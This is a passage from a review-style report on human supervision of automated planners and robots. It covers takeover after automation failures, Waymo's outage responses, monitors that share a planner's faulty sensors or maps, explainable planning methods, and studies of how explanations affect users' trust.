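Supervising is different from operating, and in some ways harder. Johnsen and Winge describe operators who are "out of the loop" and may not understand the situation when automation fails. They cite Bainbridge's 1983 "ironies of automation" argument that automating a job can make people worse at the critical tasks left to them. An engineer quoted in JPT's *Drilling automation* says operators now need training in the automation as well as in drilling.

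The accident record fits this argument. Johnsen and Winge cite a study of supply ships in which poor awareness of the situation contributed to 13 of 23 accidents, and an aviation study that identifies poor understanding of automation as a key factor in accidents and incidents. But accident studies leave out smooth takeovers, so they can show how takeovers fail but not how often.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long a driller needs to take over after hours of supervision. Without that measurement, we can't say whether a few tens of seconds is enough. In the Mærsk Gallant incident, a temporary safe state would have helped only if the software had detected the failed sensor and could have held the pressure without it.

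Practice should help crews handle automation failures, but they get little of it in normal work. According to one of the drilling studies in Johnsen and Winge's review, nobody can create irregular situations on a real rig for training, so crews must practise these failures elsewhere. The information they get during a failure also matters. When Norway's regulator audited control-room alarms in 2021 and 2022, only one installation received no remarks.

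Some designers try to avoid the handover. Johnsen and Winge report an analysis that estimated an automated well-control system would cut the risk of human failure by about 90%. The estimate comes from a comparison on paper, not a trial, and it covers a job that engineers can define in advance. A person may still be the only fallback for an unmodelled event.

### Is stopping safe?

The obvious safe state for a vehicle is stopped. A blackout in San Francisco tested this with Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city.

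Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. During a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. However, the outage also caused a backlog of confirmation requests, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park.

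*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars stopped in the middle of rides with their hazard lights flashing. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo does not say how many cars stopped or for how long, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings.

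The cars had a rule for dark traffic lights, but the human fallback failed because so many cars needed it at once. Suppose ten remote staff can each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with five requests a minute, but at 15 the queue grows by five every minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting. A company that sized its staff on the assumption that cars get into difficulty independently would see no sign of this problem in its ordinary records.

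The same event can also prevent cars from calling for help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

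Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. It responded to the outage by giving the cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This is a sensible repair, but it addresses only the kind of event that had just happened.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. San Francisco's mayor then asked for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles in emergencies and at major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, several more Waymos stalled in flooded streets (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled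 in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026).

Stopping is therefore safe only in some places and only for a certain time. The inspection robot could wait harmlessly in an empty corridor, but not in front of a fire exit. Its computer and radio use half a unit a minute, so if it returns with 10 units left and finds another robot on its dock, it can wait for 20 minutes. A supervisor needs to know how long the robot can wait and whether anyone can reach it in that time.

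### When the monitor shares the planner's error

Runtime assurance is most convincing when the planner and its monitor fail independently. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous decision on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor misses one dangerous decision in 100. If these failures are independent, both occur on one trip in 100,000. But suppose both systems rely on the same battery gauge, and its errors cause both to fail on one trip in 5,000. The combined failure rate is then about one in 5,000, some twenty times higher, and improving the planner would hardly lower it.

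If the robot's gauge reads 5 units too high, the robot still follows the rule and turns back at a reading of 37.5. It then returns with a reading of 10 but a true charge of 5, and nothing in the log looks wrong.

A shared map can do the same. Suppose that, 15 minutes into the detour, the map puts the robot at most 10 minutes from the dock through the blocked passage. A monitor that uses this map calculates that the robot needs 30 units to get home and, since it has 35, lets it carry on. But the only open route home is the 15-minute one it came by, which would leave it with 5 units. The earlier version of the rule would have turned the robot round in time because it used the time already spent driving instead of the map.

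Drilling has a subtler version of the problem. The software that Cayeux and colleagues describe estimates the friction in the well from its measurements, then uses the estimates to set its alarm limits and to decide whether to drill, clean the hole or slow down. If the friction estimate is too high, the alarm limits are too loose, and the planner also predicts fewer alarms, so it may plan less cautiously.

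Separate teams and separate sensors reduce this risk. Earth Observing One had an independently written safety monitor, and the robot could have a second gauge or a simple timer. A timer that turned the robot round after 13 minutes would work whatever the gauge showed, but it would still depend on the assumption that driving uses 2 units a minute. The planner and monitor nearly always share some assumptions, because they run on the same machine in the same surroundings and the people who wrote them have similar ideas about what can go wrong.

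End-users can look for these shared assumptions without reading code. A supervisor can ask which sensors, maps and radio links the planner shares with the monitor or the fallback, and what happens if one of them is wrong. The supervisor can also trigger the fallback during a quiet shift and time how long the machine stays safe and how long it takes someone to reach it.

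## How can a planner explain its plan, or a change of plan?

When the monitor correctly turns the inspection robot back just before it reaches valve A, the supervisor sees only that the robot returned without a picture, and will want to know why.

Researchers in *explainable planning* build software that answers such questions. Users often recognise the actions and goals in a domain model from their own work, so plans should be easier to explain than the output of a neural network. But users rarely want a description of how the planner searched. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) also warn against stating the obvious, such as that the planner chose an action because it led towards the goal. In their view, people who ask for an explanation want a specific piece of information that they lack and expect the system to have.

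### What users ask

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected questions from 15 people with no background in planning. The participants watched animations of three plans, in which a family crossed a river by boat, trucks and aircraft delivered six packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. They replayed each video until they ran out of questions.

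Of the 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions. About 90% were *contrastive*, meaning they compared something in the plan with an alternative ("why A rather than B?"), though participants often didn't state the alternative.

| Question | Times asked |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan at all? | 75 |
| Why this action here, and not that one? | 35 |
| Why is this action missing? | 17 |
| Why does this action happen at this time? | 14 |
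| Why are these two actions in this order? | 10 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

For two of the videos, the researchers told participants to ask only about the plan's decisions, which favours "why" questions. But participants had no such instruction for the first video, and 65 of their 67 questions about it were also "why" questions. A more serious limitation is that the videos showed simple puzzles in which nothing went wrong. Krarup and colleagues mention a study of another task in which over 70% of the questions were of a different type, and the most common ones were about hidden information on the current or past state. A supervisor whose robot is overdue will probably also start by asking where it is and what happened.

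Users also ask different questions as they gain experience with a planner. When a planner took over drilling operations, users first asked how the model worked so they could check it. As they came to understand and trust it, they asked more about particular actions and alternatives.

Some users need help asking useful questions. In a pilot study reported in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), lay users often struggled to phrase their questions and asked only a narrow range of them. The researchers' system therefore suggests questions. It uses language models to translate between everyday language and the planner's language, while the planner produces the plans.

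### Replanning with the user's alternative

The most direct answer to "why A rather than B?" is a plan that contains B. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, give the example of two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, that have to move two pallets to new shelves. A robot must scan a shelf before either of them can store a pallet there, and it can't scan while carrying one. The plan takes 20 units of time. The user notices that Tom drives away from a waiting pallet and asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. The software then works as follows:

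1. It turns the question into a constraint: at this point in the plan, Tom loads the pallet instead of driving off.
2. It adds the constraint to a copy of the planning problem.
3. The original planner makes a new plan from the copy.
4. VAL checks the new plan against the original model, so the user does not have to trust the altered copy.
5. The user compares the two plans and can ask another question about either.

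The new plan takes 23.5 units, so picking up the pallet seems to add 3.5. But Tom only loads the pallet, puts it straight back on the same shelf and carries on as before. Loading takes 2 units and unloading 1.5, which accounts for the whole difference. A better answer, which the model contains, is that nobody had scanned the pallet's destination yet, and Tom could not have scanned it while carrying the pallet. Cashmore and colleagues propose that the software should detect such redundant actions and keep searching for a plan in which the user's suggestion contributes to the goal.

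*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) shows other ways a new plan can miss the point of a user's question. In its example, the user wants one truck to deliver both packages, keeping the other in reserve, and asks for the second package to go on the first truck. When the planner replanned from the beginning, it swapped the two packages and still used both trucks. When it replanned only from the moment after loading, it used one truck but kept an earlier step, no longer needed, in which a second driver walked a long way to the trucks. Planning the parts before and after the suggested action separately gave a sensible result here, but it can lose the context of the question in other cases.

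A user may have to ask several questions to learn the real reason for a planner's choice. In an example by Fox and colleagues, a user asks why a particular one of two rovers collects a rock sample. If the other rover collected it, the plan would take 63 units of time instead of 53. That is a reason to prefer the original plan, but it doesn't explain why the other rover would do all the work in the slower one. The rock sample is the only job the first rover can do, because it can't reach the soil site and doesn't carry the right camera.

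Planners often can't guarantee the best plan for a hard problem, so a user's suggestion can lead to a better one. Krarup and colleagues found that adding a user's constraint to harder problems sometimes improved the result considerably. Their users wanted a deeper explanation than two plans side by side with the differences highlighted.

Suppose the supervisor of the inspection robot asks, "Why not inspect valve B too?" Valve B is at best 9 minutes' drive from valve A and 9 from the dock, so including it adds 8 minutes of driving and 5 of inspection. That raises the trip's energy use from 45 units to 66, but the robot has only 65. The planner therefore has no second plan to show, so the supervisor needs a different kind of answer.

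### Correcting the user's picture of the domain

A plan may look wrong because the user's understanding of the domain differs from the planner's model. *Model reconciliation* looks for the smallest correction to the user's understanding that makes the plan look right. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. Tucking the arm looks like a wasted step to a user who thinks the robot can drive in any posture.

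This user is missing three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The software searches through possible sets of corrections for the smallest one that satisfies

*C*(*π*, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′).

*M*′ is the user's model after the corrections, *C*(*π*, *M*′) is the cost of the robot's plan *π* in that model, and *C*\*(*M*′) is the cost of the best plan in it. In this case, it is enough to add one correction, that driving requires a tucked arm.

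Such a short explanation can stop justifying the plan once the user learns more about the robot. If the user learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan looks wrong again because it has no step for lowering the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define explanations that remain valid whatever further corrections the user receives. For the Fetch robot, such an explanation must include a second correction, that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

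The method suits a case where the inspection robot is at valve A with 40 units left after one camera failure, and drives home without retrying. A supervisor who believes the drive home always takes 10 minutes would expect it to retry and return with 15 units. The correction "the drive home can take 14 minutes" resolves the disagreement, because the supervisor can then see that a retry could breach the reserve.

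However, the software needs to know what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the software has the user's model in the same formal language as its own, and that the user is as good at planning as the planner. A later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), relaxes the first assumption with methods that work from partly known models or learn from users' feedback. But as *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out, the "mental model" in such methods is only the system's estimate of the user's model. Users' beliefs can also differ, so three supervisors who share a robot may need three different corrections.

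### Showing what the alternative would cost

A single alternative plan may differ from the original in ways that have nothing to do with the user's question. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) instead look for properties that all the alternatives share. If every plan with property *p* lacks property *q*, the answer to "why not *p*?" is "because then we would lose *q*".

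In their example, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages, but not all three. If the user asks why the plan leaves out the first package, the answer is that delivering it would mean leaving out one of the others. With 16 units of fuel, the truck could deliver all three.

To find such conflicts, the software can have a planner test whether all the goals are achievable together. If they aren't, it removes one goal at a time until it has the *minimal unsolvable goal subsets*, which are sets of goals that are impossible together but become possible if any one goal is dropped. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra goal, so 20 goals could require over a million tests. Answering a specific question takes less work, because the software can treat the goals in the question as fixed.

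If the supervisor adds valve B, the inspection robot has three goals: inspect A, inspect B and return to the dock. It can achieve any two of them, but not all three. Fouilhé and colleagues also calculate *minimal correction sets*, the smallest sets of goals that the user could give up to make the rest possible. Here the supervisor can skip valve A, skip valve B, or give up the return and have someone fetch the robot from the last valve. A supervisor who blamed the 10-unit reserve would learn from this answer that giving it up would not help, because the trip needs one unit more than a full battery holds.

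### Finding the constraint to relax

People who schedule the Perseverance rover's day need to know why an activity they asked for isn't in the schedule. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built to help them. The scheduler places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. This suits the rover's slow processor, but there may be no suitable slot left for an activity when its turn comes.

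Crosscheck first finds the earliest point in the priority order at which the missing activity no longer fits. It reruns the scheduler with only the top half of the higher-priority activities. If the missing activity still doesn't fit, the obstacle is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other half. Repeated halving finds the point in about seven runs for 100 activities.

Crosscheck then compares the lists of periods that would satisfy each of the activity's constraints, such as its permitted start times, the activities that must come before it and its use of the robotic arm. It checks single constraints, then pairs, then groups of three, until it finds the smallest group with no period in common. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never found a smallest group with more than three constraints.

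If the constraints do share a period, the obstacle is something that affects the whole rover, such as a low battery, too much power in use at once or too little time asleep. For energy shortages, Crosscheck lists the earlier activities by how much energy they use. In one example, preheating for driving and for the arm used the most. The scheduler adds such heating automatically, so the scientists who requested the activities might not have thought of it.

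The user decides what to relax. If an activity fails because the drill isn't stowed, the user can add an activity that stows it. If an activity clashes with a radio session, widening its permitted start times is more realistic than changing the radio rules. Another obstacle may then turn up on the next run.

According to Agrawal and colleagues, the mission's science planners tested Crosscheck weekly during its development and could usually see from its notes what they had to change. The researchers built the tool themselves and give no success rate. They also report that people without a scheduling background found some of its terms unfamiliar. The energy list wrongly included activities from before the battery was last full, which cannot have caused a later shortage.

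An activity may still be possible even if the scheduler finds no slot for it. Suppose a robot has two one-hour jobs. The first can start at one or two o'clock, but the second only at one. If the scheduler puts the first job at one, it cannot fit the second, although both would fit if the first moved to two. Crosscheck's explanation would correctly describe what the scheduler did, but a user who took it as proof that the second job was impossible might give up that job unnecessarily.

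### When no plan turns up and quantities change continuously

Telling "impossible" from "not found" is even harder when quantities such as charge or temperature change continuously. For these *hybrid systems*, no procedure can always determine whether a plan exists. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, therefore proves only that no plan exists up to a set length, allowing for a small numerical tolerance. The thesis also extends contrastive explanation and model reconciliation to these systems.

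A bare proof that no plan exists is a poor explanation, so researchers look for the point where every attempt fails. For classical planning, *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) simplifies the problem until a solution exists and identifies the facts that every solution must achieve at some point. It then restores the missing details and finds one of those facts that can no longer be achieved. Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, apply a similar idea to continuous change by looking for an unreachable state that every plan would have to pass through.

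If the inspection robot visits valve A and then valve B, it finishes at B with 17 units of charge and needs 18 to get home. In the opposite order, it finishes at A with 19 and needs 20. Any successful plan must reach a state in which the robot has inspected both valves and has enough charge to return, but both orders leave it one unit short. This explanation is more useful to a supervisor than "no plan found", because the supervisor could then ask, for example, whether the battery can take a little more charge.

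### How people explain a worse plan

These methods can produce many correct explanations for one question, so designers have to choose which to give. To see what people do, Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 participants four planning problems and asked each person eight questions about why an added constraint made the plan worse or impossible (*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, 2026).

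In one problem, a truck delivers cereals to a grocer and meat to a butcher. The refrigerated truck visits the grocer first and drives for 25 minutes in total. Without refrigeration, the meat spoils after 21 minutes, so the truck has to visit the butcher first and drives for 35. To test whether a detail causes such a difference, the researchers remove it from the problem and compare the best plans again. The share of the difference that it explains is

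1 − *D*′/*D*,

where *D* is the original difference in quality and *D*′ is what remains. If meat never spoiled, both trucks could take the shorter route, so *D*′ would be zero and the spoiling explains the whole difference. Removing the distance between two towns might also make the plans equal, but it could change the original plan as well, which makes it a less natural explanation.

The participants wrote 160 explanations, of which 123 gave a cause and 37 only described how the plans differed. In 94% of them, the researchers found at least one such removable detail. Of the 265 details, 60% explained the whole difference, but 48 explained none of it. In a satellite problem, for example, participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although this could happen alongside other work and caused no delay.

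Krarup and colleagues recommend that software give minimal explanations that account for the whole difference. Support for this is mixed, because just under half of the explanations with an identifiable detail contained only one such detail. The study also shows how people write explanations, not which ones help readers, and software should not copy the writers' mistakes.

### Explaining a plan that has just changed

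Fox and colleagues list two questions that users ask while a plan is running: why the machine needs to replan, and why it doesn't need to when something looks different. In their example, an underwater vehicle on an inspection mission observes at time 215 that it can't travel directly between two waypoints. The software keeps a list, much like PLANEX's, of the facts that the plan's actions need, and finds that a journey at time 401 depends on this connection. The operator learns what has changed and which later action it affects, well before that journey is due to start. If a change affects nothing on the list and the timing still works, that explains why the vehicle can carry on.

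A supervisor also needs to know what the new plan assumes and what it gives up. The table shows what the inspection robot could report after two surprises.

| | Camera fails at valve A | Drive to valve A is too slow |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | No usable image | Not at A after 13.75 minutes |
| What the new plan assumes | 40 units left; up to 14 minutes to get home | 37.5 units left; the way back takes no longer than the way out |
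| What the new plan gives up | A second attempt, which could leave only 7 units at the dock | Tonight's inspection of A |
| Cause | Unknown camera fault | Unknown |

The last row matters because the software may have no way to represent the true cause. The underwater vehicle could report a blocked route because its model contained the connection as a fact. The inspection robot's model doesn't include blocked passages, so if its software picked the nearest cause it could represent, it might report a slow floor. The supervisor might then send the robot out again, whereas a report of "cause unknown" would give them a reason to go and look.

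A planner can shorten its explanation by changing less of the plan. *The Metrics Matter!* (2014) describes how a planner can keep its new plan close to the old one, because any difference may need explaining to a supervisor. A common measure of the difference counts the actions dropped and added. This is a crude guide to what matters, since a robot that skips its only inspection drops just one action, and putting the same actions in a different order counts as no change.

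Software can also show only the conflicts that arose from the surprise. When a user revises a plan in stages, the method in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) similarly shows only the conflicts that involve the latest change. After a sudden loss of charge, a supervisor could see just the goals that no longer fit because of it.

How long a user has to read an explanation depends on how long the machine can wait. The explanations in the 2026 study ranged from 7 to 88 words, and the longest would take 22 seconds to read at about four words a second. A drilling rig's temporary safe state may last only a few tens of seconds, so the driller could spend most of it reading. It seems sensible to begin with one line on what changed and what the driller has to do, and to give the rest on request, but neither of the two studies by Krarup and colleagues tested people under time pressure.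 Perseverance's operators have more time. IAF's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover's Onboard Planner took control in October 2023. The planner revises plans far from any supervisor, and people on Earth work out afterwards what happened.

### When the model is wrong

All these methods base their explanations on the planner's model. An explanation can therefore be *faithful*, giving the real reason for the plan, and still mislead the user about the world if the model is wrong.

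The robot on the detour round the scaffolding has an outdated map that puts the dock at most 10 minutes away, but the only open route takes 15. If the supervisor asks why the robot doesn't turn back, the software answers that turning back now would lose the inspection for no benefit. That is the robot's actual reason for carrying on, but it is already too late to get back to the dock with the reserve intact. VAL would not catch the mistake, because it would use the same map.

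Model reconciliation could do the most harm here, because its corrections only move the user's model towards the planner's. It would wrongly correct a supervisor who had seen the scaffolding and expected a 15-minute drive. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the user could instead argue back and get the robot's model changed, but their method does not cover this.

Users may also be unable to ask about something the model lacks. Krarup and colleagues require the user and the planner to share a vocabulary of actions, objects and facts. A supervisor can't ask why the robot doesn't wait for another robot to leave the dock if the model has no second robot and no action for waiting.

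An explanation can still expose a wrong model if it includes the figures behind the decision. A supervisor who has walked past the scaffolding can reject the claim that "the dock is at most 10 minutes away", but would not spot the error from "turning back would lose the inspection". Krarup and colleagues accept that a user may conclude that the planner's model is deficient and prefer their own plan. The supervisor could then forbid the blocked passage and get a new plan. However, in Krarup and colleagues' method, such a constraint applies only to the current problem. Unless someone also corrects the map, tomorrow night's plan may send the robot back into the scaffolding.

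## Do explanations make users' confidence better founded?

An explanation might please the inspection robot's supervisor, help them understand the plan better, make them better at telling sound plans from unsound ones, or reduce accidents. None of these benefits guarantees the others. A supervisor could enjoy an explanation and learn nothing from it, or understand a plan perfectly and still send the robot into a passage full of scaffolding. Researchers often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

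*Appropriate reliance* is the outcome closest to well-founded confidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. It resembles Lee and See's calibrated trust, but researchers can measure it from people's behavior rather than their reported feelings.

### Liking the explanation

In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations for motion planners, which work out how a robot should move its arms and body. They showed four explanations to 29 roboticists with more than a year's experience of such planners. One was that the planner would have found the path the user expected if it had run for 30 seconds instead of 10. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for every explanation, compared with 4 for the way the roboticists' usual planners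 explain failures. Three roboticists also wanted to know why the expected path took longer to find. The study did not test whether anyone understood the planner better or could predict its next failure.

In *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024), 128 people judged weekly schedules for the appliances and battery in two fictional homes. About half could change the requirements and see how much more the alternative schedule would cost, while the rest saw only the recommended schedule. People who had these explanations were more satisfied, scoring 5.7 out of 7 against 5.3 for one home and 5.6 against 5.0 for the other. They also rated their own understanding slightly higher, but not significantly.

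These results are weaker than they look. The researchers used one-sided tests, and only the second home's satisfaction result would remain significant with two-sided tests. The group given explanations also spent a median of 55 minutes on the study, compared with 15 for the other group, partly because they had to wait for the planner. Most importantly, every recommended schedule was the cheapest one that met the stated requirements, so the study can't show whether explanations would also have made people happier with a bad schedule.

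The model left out the rule that a dryer should run after the washer has finished. In their comments, participants without explanations mostly questioned the timing of single tasks, while those with explanations did so less and mostly asked about the washer and dryer. Perhaps the explanations settled their doubts about the planner's choices and left them free to notice a gap in the model. There were only a handful of comments, but a supervisor needs this kind of benefit.

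*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) found that explanations can lower confidence in a system that is behaving correctly. Winikoff showed 104 people six scenarios with a pancake-making robot or a search-and-rescue drone. One group read a full list of reasons for each action, another read a shorter contrastive explanation, and a third read no explanation. The contrastive explanations produced more trust than the full ones, but neither produced significantly more than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less likely than those who read none to believe that the system had done the right thing. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

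People didn't consistently prefer the explanations that earned more trust. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation covered only why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff thinks readers may not have had tossing in mind. Software that has to guess which alternative a user has in mind can easily explain its choice against the wrong one.

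### Understanding the plan

*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) tested understanding more directly. Participants received a delivery problem with a deliberate error in its description, such as a missing rule that aircraft can fly only between hubs. They made a plan, received a correction as text or pictures, answered seven questions about it and then tried to repair their plan. The analysis covered 169 people.

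People who saw pictures answered an average of 5.4 questions correctly, against 4.8 for those who read text, and the difference was statistically significant. They also repaired their plans more often (70% against 63%) and faster, but chance could explain both differences. Eleven people answered at least six questions correctly and still failed to repair their plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors, but on a real machine a typing error can matter as much as a misunderstanding. Every group received an explanation, so the study had no baseline for comparison. The correction was also always right, and if the planner's own model were wrong, people would learn the error more effectively from clearer pictures.

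The largest planning studies tested explanations of conflicts between goals, of the form "if you want this, you have to give up that". In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2021) recruited 40 people for each of three tasks and reported that those with explanations tended to find better compromises. A larger version, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022), had 100 people per task. Participants chose which goals to pursue, aiming for as many points as possible, and earned a bonus for a high score. Half could ask about conflicts.

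| Task | Conflicts between goals | Advantage of the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Family's afternoon | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Package delivery | 37 | Significant from about 15 minutes |
| Mars rover | 102 | Not significant |

The scores measure performance, so this is better evidence than a satisfaction rating. But the researchers removed people who never asked a question, which they could do only in the group with explanations. This removed a quarter of the first-time users in that group. Suppose explanations have no effect, and three quarters of people try hard and score 80% while the rest score 60%. A complete group then averages 75%. If the researchers drop the unmotivated quarter from the group with explanations, its average rises to 80% and explanations seem to help. Nobody knows how much of the real difference arose this way, because the people who asked nothing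 may not have been the weakest planners.

Participants rated the explanations at about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three tasks, including the rover task, where the benefit was unclear. Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a more recent study, in which 131 people did a harder version of the family task. Half chose from fixed questions and received template answers, and the other half conversed with the language-model system. Those who conversed found the explanations significantly more helpful, but they averaged 20.8 points out of a possible 27, against 20.5 for those given template answers. The study had no group without explanations, so it does not test the earlier result.

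Eifler and colleagues asked the group without explanations what they would have liked to know, and 14% of the answers were about the model's rules, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. A supervisor who asks such questions is checking the model's assumptions, which explanations of conflicting goals rely on but don't test.

### Telling good plans from bad ones

Researchers have to include some bad advice to measure appropriate reliance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, where 30 people decided whether to accept plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. A classical planner was always right, and a language model was right half the time. People judged 88% of the language model's plans correctly when they saw explanations, compared with 76% when they didn't. Their trust in the planner didn't change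 significantly.

The explanations in this study included the verdict, so people read that a plan was wrong, and which step was at fault, before they judged it. People without explanations had to judge the plan before learning the verdict. The study is therefore better evidence for showing users the output of a validator such as VAL than for explaining a planner's reasons. Even with these explanations, people misjudged about one plan in eight.

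Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven types of explanation with no explanation. Their 286 participants answered questions about short stories with advice from a software agent. In the main part of the study, the agent was wrong on 5 of 14 questions, and on those its explanation supported the wrong answer. People trusted the agent more when they found it easier to understand, with a correlation of 0.56. But no type of explanation significantly changed their trust, their accuracy, or how often they accepted right or wrong advice. The correlation therefore doesn't show that better explanations earn more trust, since it may be that trusting people also rate explanations higher.

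Newer work confirms that explanations do little to help people detect errors, and suggests that they can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved people's decisions overall, but only because people followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. They followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, even though agreement was by design unrelated to accuracy. Disagreement did not change their decisions.

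Explanations can improve a supervisor's decisions overall while making safety worse. In a hypothetical case, a planner proposes 100 plans, 75 of them sound, and explanations make the supervisor 12 percentage points more likely to accept any plan, sound or not. On average, the supervisor then accepts 9 more sound plans and 3 more unsound ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
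| Sound plans accepted, out of 75 | 60 | 69 |
| Bad plans accepted, out of 25 | 10 | 13 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 75 | 81 |

With the explanations, the supervisor makes six more correct decisions but also lets the robot carry out three more bad plans. If accepting a bad plan counts as ten errors and rejecting a sound one counts as one, the total rises from 115 to 136. A reader who saw only the last row would recommend the explanations.

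Earlier studies had similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's explanations made users less accurate when its answer was wrong.

Explanations may be more useful against disuse. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust was low reduced how often users rejected correct advice by 13 to 31%. Showing them all the time was less useful, and in one task it made people with low trust reject more correct advice. An explanation at the right moment could therefore help a driller who keeps turning off a sound planner, but the software would first have to detect that the driller's trust was low and that this was a mistake.

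### Following a robot that has already failed

People can also rely too much on a machine that explains nothing. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot first guided 26 people in an ordinary task. The researchers then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes before.

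All 13 people who had seen the robot perform poorly still followed it, which is strong evidence that most similar people would do the same in that situation. If fewer than 79% of such people would follow the robot, the chance of all 13 doing so would be below 5%. However, people in a smoky corridor may follow a bad guide because they have no better idea, so following the robot doesn't necessarily mean they trust it.

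According to CBS News, the researchers think people saw the robot as an authority figure. People were less willing to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency. This is worrying for a plant supervisor, because seeing the robot fail on a quiet day may make people sensibly cautious on other quiet days but have little effect when an alarm sounds.

Advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated this response and made people more confident, even though the advice was usually wrong. For the robot's supervisor, "I don't know" is often the correct answer, because the robot then stays at its dock until someone has looked at the passage.

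### Other ways to calibrate trust

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make users weigh the evidence themselves and those that help users understand the system and how reliable it is. *Cognitive forcing*, which makes accepting advice take more effort, is a remedy of the first kind. Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces over-reliance but creates more work for the user. For example, a plant could require the supervisor to note which passages are clear before the software displays its plan.

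*Stated uncertainty* has helped people in some studies. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites studies in which confidence scores improved medical diagnoses, and others in which ranges led to better decisions than single figures. But participants in Silva and colleagues' study rated probability scores as the least understandable type of explanation, and the scores didn't change how often they accepted wrong advice. A planner also calculates its uncertainty from its model, so the figure it gives wouldn't change if a passage were blocked by scaffolding that its model doesn't include.

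Describing the system's limits may work better than giving a probability or a list of reasons. *AI, Take the Wheel* also cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations improved reliance when they showed where and why the AI might fail. For the robot, such an explanation would be the plain list of assumptions that the supervisor compares with the day's work permits.

Seeing failures affects trust, at least when people are calm. In Chen and colleagues' study, people rated their trust in the classical planner at 5.7 out of 7 and the language model at 4.0, even before learning whether each plan was correct. But the evacuation study suggests that people can lose this caution under pressure, and an operator who has seen one type of failure may not recognise another.

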